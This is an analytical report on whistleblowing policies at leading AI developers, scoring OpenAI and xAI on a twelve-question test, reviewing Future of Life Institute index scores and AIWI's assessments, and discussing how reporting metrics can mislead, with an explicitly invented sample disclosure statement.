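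A fourth mark, "cannot tell", covers cases where the company's documents don't mention the subject or refer to an internal policy that outsiders cannot read. An assessor should give a zero only when the company's own words show that a protection is missing. Otherwise a company that forgot to mention former employees would get the same mark as one that deliberately excluded them.

The test leaves out the burden of proof and interim relief, because these depend mainly on courts.

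### Which policies are public

The most recent systematic check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Of nine leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy, and only OpenAI's was a full one. Anthropic's public policy covers breaches of its safety framework, and the company told the institute that a separate internal policy covers breaches of the law and of other company rules. The public policy now also lets staff make informal inquiries about a possible breach, which should help people who are unsure whether they have anything to report.

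The other seven had published fragments or nothing:

- Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but neither Google nor Google DeepMind has published the policy behind it.
- Meta gives its staff a whistleblower policy and summarises it in its public code of conduct. It was also developing a procedure for AI risks, under which reports would go to the chief AI officer, among others. That would be awkward if the report was about the chief AI officer.
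- Mistral and Alibaba Cloud mention internal whistleblowing rules that outsiders cannot read.
- xAI had no public policy. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), its explanation for keeping the policy private was "Only applies to xAI employees".
- The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

xAI's reason is a weak one, since people deciding whether to work there might like to read the policy first. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for a campaign to get these policies published, argues that they contain no trade secrets and that firms such as ASML and Heineken publish theirs. AIWI rates six developers on transparency alone. All six reach level 0, which means admitting that a policy exists. Only OpenAI reaches level 1, a public policy, and nobody reaches level 2, which requires evidence of how the system performs.

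### OpenAI and xAI, line by line

OpenAI is a good strong example because outsiders can check its January 2026 policy, and xAI is a useful weak one. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, so its marks are based on a published statement about its employees' right to approach government agencies and on the institute's account and scoring of its 2025 answers.

| Question | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
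| 1. Scope | 2: covers both | 1: mentions imminent threats to public safety |
| 2. People | 1: contractors everywhere, former staff only in the EU | 0: only employees |
| 3. Agreements | 1: exceptions for internal reports and regulators | Cannot tell |
| 4. Retaliation | 2: covers subtle forms, with dismissal as a possible penalty | 1: a general ban |
| 5. Mistakes | 2: a reasonable belief is enough | 2: a good-faith standard |
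| 6. Confidentiality and anonymity | 2: both | 1: some confidentiality |
| 7. Reports about executives | 1: the compliance team may pass them to the board | Cannot tell |
| 8. Investigation | 1: formal investigations only for misconduct | 1: some independence, few details |
| 9. Outcome | 1: a deadline only for misconduct | Cannot tell |
| 10. Authorities | 2: at any time, without notice | 1: imminent threats to public safety |
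| 11. Public disclosure | 1: only in the EU | Cannot tell |
| 12. Measurement | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| **Points** | **16** | **7** |

Some of OpenAI's marks are debatable. OpenAI tells staff that its compliance team can exchange messages with people who use the anonymous line without learning who they are. That seems enough for full marks on question 6, yet the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for two-way anonymous reporting. On question 7, the institute gave full marks for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, although OpenAI's policy lists no direct line to the board and AIWI did not find one either.

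The answers to questions 8 and 9 depend on how OpenAI classifies a report. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For an "AI Safety Concern", the compliance team and relevant experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and states that it is not a formal investigation.

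The contractor who found the missing test would probably fall under the second procedure. OpenAI lists a failure to follow its safety framework as an example of a safety concern, and it counts only intentional breaches of AI policy as misconduct. The contractor doesn't know whether anyone meant to mislead. They could therefore follow the policy and still have no date for an answer, even with a launch three weeks away. AIWI also points out that the policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that California's AI law requires.

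### What happens when missing information counts as failure

| How to treat "cannot tell" | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the question out | 16 of 22 (73%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Count it as failure | 16 of 24 (67%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Assume the best | 18 of 24 (75%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

OpenAI's result hardly changes, because only one answer is missing. xAI's could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

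Counting missing answers as failures makes sense for someone deciding where to work, because an employee can't rely on a protection that nobody has shown them. It also gives companies a reason to publish. But it is a poor way to describe how xAI treats its staff. An assessor should give the score with and without missing answers counted as failures, along with the number of missing answers.

The total also gives all twelve questions equal weight. A company could score 22 out of 24 even if its contracts forbid people to contact a regulator, and that one zero ought to worry staff more than several points lost on other questions.

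### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses three whistleblowing indicators: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To judge the policy's quality, it scores 29 items from 0 to 10 and averages them within five groups. The items come from ISO 37002, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the EU directive, with some additions for AI. Missing information scores 0. The evidence includes companies' answers to a survey, so a company can score well without publishing its policy.

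| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

xAI scored 1.0 in July, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. The zeros for governance are the most useful result. Apart from Meta's training programme, no company got a single point for measuring effectiveness, keeping secure records or having outsiders check the system. These are the parts of ISO 37002 that would reveal whether the rest works.

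The ranking of the top three means very little. If OpenAI had received 10 for two-way anonymous reporting, its overall score would have been 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. Google's four AI-specific marks are all 10, but the table gives their average as 9. Correcting that average would put Google first with 5.8.

The marks are also noisy between the two editions. Google DeepMind told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous survey, yet Google's mark for confidentiality rose from 2 (Future of Life Institute, 2025) to 8, and its mark for two-way anonymous reporting fell from 10 to 0. The assessors evidently read the same evidence differently.

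Meta's score more than doubled. According to Fortune (2025), Meta had been the only one of five American companies not to answer the previous survey, so much of the improvement probably came from answering this one. Meta also received 8 for AI-specific provisions while it was still developing its procedure for AI risks.

A panel of seven experts then grades each company on governance and accountability as a whole. They see the whistleblowing scores but can weigh them as they like, alongside matters such as company structure. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The panel thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat staff in line with their own policies.

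Meta is the clearest case. The company argued that a memoir by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director there, violated a non-disparagement agreement. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The dispute is not about AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta could reasonably take notice of it.

### AIWI's review and the companies' replies

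AIWI examined OpenAI's 2024 policy in more depth, comparing it with the EU directive and Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems. It did not score the policy against ISO 37002, although the standard's convenor, Wim Vandekerckhove, was among the reviewers. Neither AIWI nor the Future of Life Institute names the Council of Europe's Recommendation as a basis for its assessment.

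In January 2026, AIWI judged that the new policy had dealt with eight of its 13 recommendations significantly or in part, including three of the five it considered critical. The remaining problems included the lack of an appeal, doubts about whether staff could enforce the policy in court, and the absence of any explanation of how the company monitors the system. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived, so the findings may not have prompted every change.

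The two assessments are not fully independent, because AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality. AIWI's campaign also gives it an interest in praising companies that publish their policies, though it listed many faults alongside its praise for OpenAI. Ranking high among AI developers may not mean much. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three, while the institute's index has Google near the top.

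In its survey, the institute asked companies which forms of retaliation their policies explicitly prohibit. OpenAI objected to the wording because its policy bans all retaliation and the law already treats dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as examples. This is a fair point about the law, but an engineer worried about losing their job may not know the law.

Another answer shows why assessors need to compare survey answers with policies. OpenAI chose the option "broadly protected" when asked about disclosures to outsiders, including regulators, journalists and civil society groups. But its explanatory note mentioned only public agencies, and outside the EU its policy does not protect people who talk to a journalist.

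### Whether staff know and trust their channels

There is very little evidence on this. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working life harder. One wrote that asking about the procedures "feels uncomfortable". Another former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took the whistleblowing training.

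AIWI gives no sample size or percentages for these interviews and does not explain how it found the interviewees. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may well be unhappier than their colleagues, so the interviews show that the problem exists at some companies, but not how common it is. AIWI has since developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The survey records no IP addresses, which should make frightened people more willing to answer but makes it harder to confirm that they work where they say they do.

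A company could find out fairly cheaply whether its own staff feel able to raise safety concerns without fear. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for at least 70% to agree in an anonymised survey that they can. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the remaining 30% might include most of the people who test dangerous models. The company should therefore report the safety teams' results separately if those teams are large enough to keep individual answers anonymous.

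### What the figures would reveal, and how they mislead

In September 2026, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* described emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Nobody could have learned this from OpenAI's policy, which tells managers to take concerns seriously and earns 16 points in the test above.

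The emails also show how an accurate count of reports could mislead. OpenAI advises staff that safety concerns are often best raised through normal business channels. If the company counted only reports to the compliance team or the anonymous line, it could publish a low number that left out these warnings.

A low number of reports may also mean that people are afraid to make them. Insurance Journal (2024) describes a survey by the accountancy firm EY of 5,464 directors, managers and staff in 53 countries. Of those who had used a whistleblowing hotline, 54% had faced pressure not to. People who gave in to such pressure would be missing from a company's count. AIWI also cites a 2020 study from George Washington University of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.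 Good management may explain both, in which case collecting more reports would not by itself make a company safer.

A developer can easily shorten its time to closure by handling cases badly. OpenAI's compliance team might take only an afternoon to conclude, perhaps correctly, that the right people had already made a decision. An outsider should ask how many cases ended this way and whether anyone repeated a test or delayed a launch because of a report. The median time to closure also leaves out open cases, which may be the most serious.

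The share of reports that a company upholds is hard to interpret. It could fall because investigators have started to protect managers, or because staff have become confident enough to report things they are less sure about. A company can also raise the share by rejecting weak reports before they count as cases. For safety reports, a company would do better to publish how often the investigator confirmed the facts and, separately, how often the company changed something. In the contractor's case, for example, the facts were right even though the model turned out to be below the danger limit.

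Counts of retaliation claims leave out people who left quietly or signed a settlement. The share of whistleblowers still at the company a year after reporting is a useful check, provided the company also gives the figure for comparable staff.

The share of retaliation cases brought by internal reporters doesn't show that going outside is safer. AIWI, which suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation, cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people report internally first, so they would bring most of the cases even if every channel were equally dangerous. The figure is still a good reason to see a lawyer early, as AIWI advises.

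A developer with about 2,000 staff could put the most useful figures into a short annual statement like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

> Last year we received 34 reports through all channels, including managers. Seven were about the safety of our models. We closed five of these in a median of 24 days, and the other two are still open after more than three months. We confirmed the facts in three and delayed one launch. Of the 26 people who gave their names, 21 still work here, about the same share as among other staff. Two complained of retaliation, and an outside reviewer agreed with one of them. Another firm ran an anonymous survey, and 68% of our staff and contractors replied. Of those, 64% knew where to report a dangerous model and 52% expected us to act on the report.

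If a company published figures showing that barely half its staff expect a warning to make any difference, a newspaper could easily turn them into a story. Companies know this, which is probably one reason none of the six that AIWI rated publishes such figures. A developer that receives only one or two safety reports a year should combine the figures for several years, so that colleagues cannot work out who made the reports.
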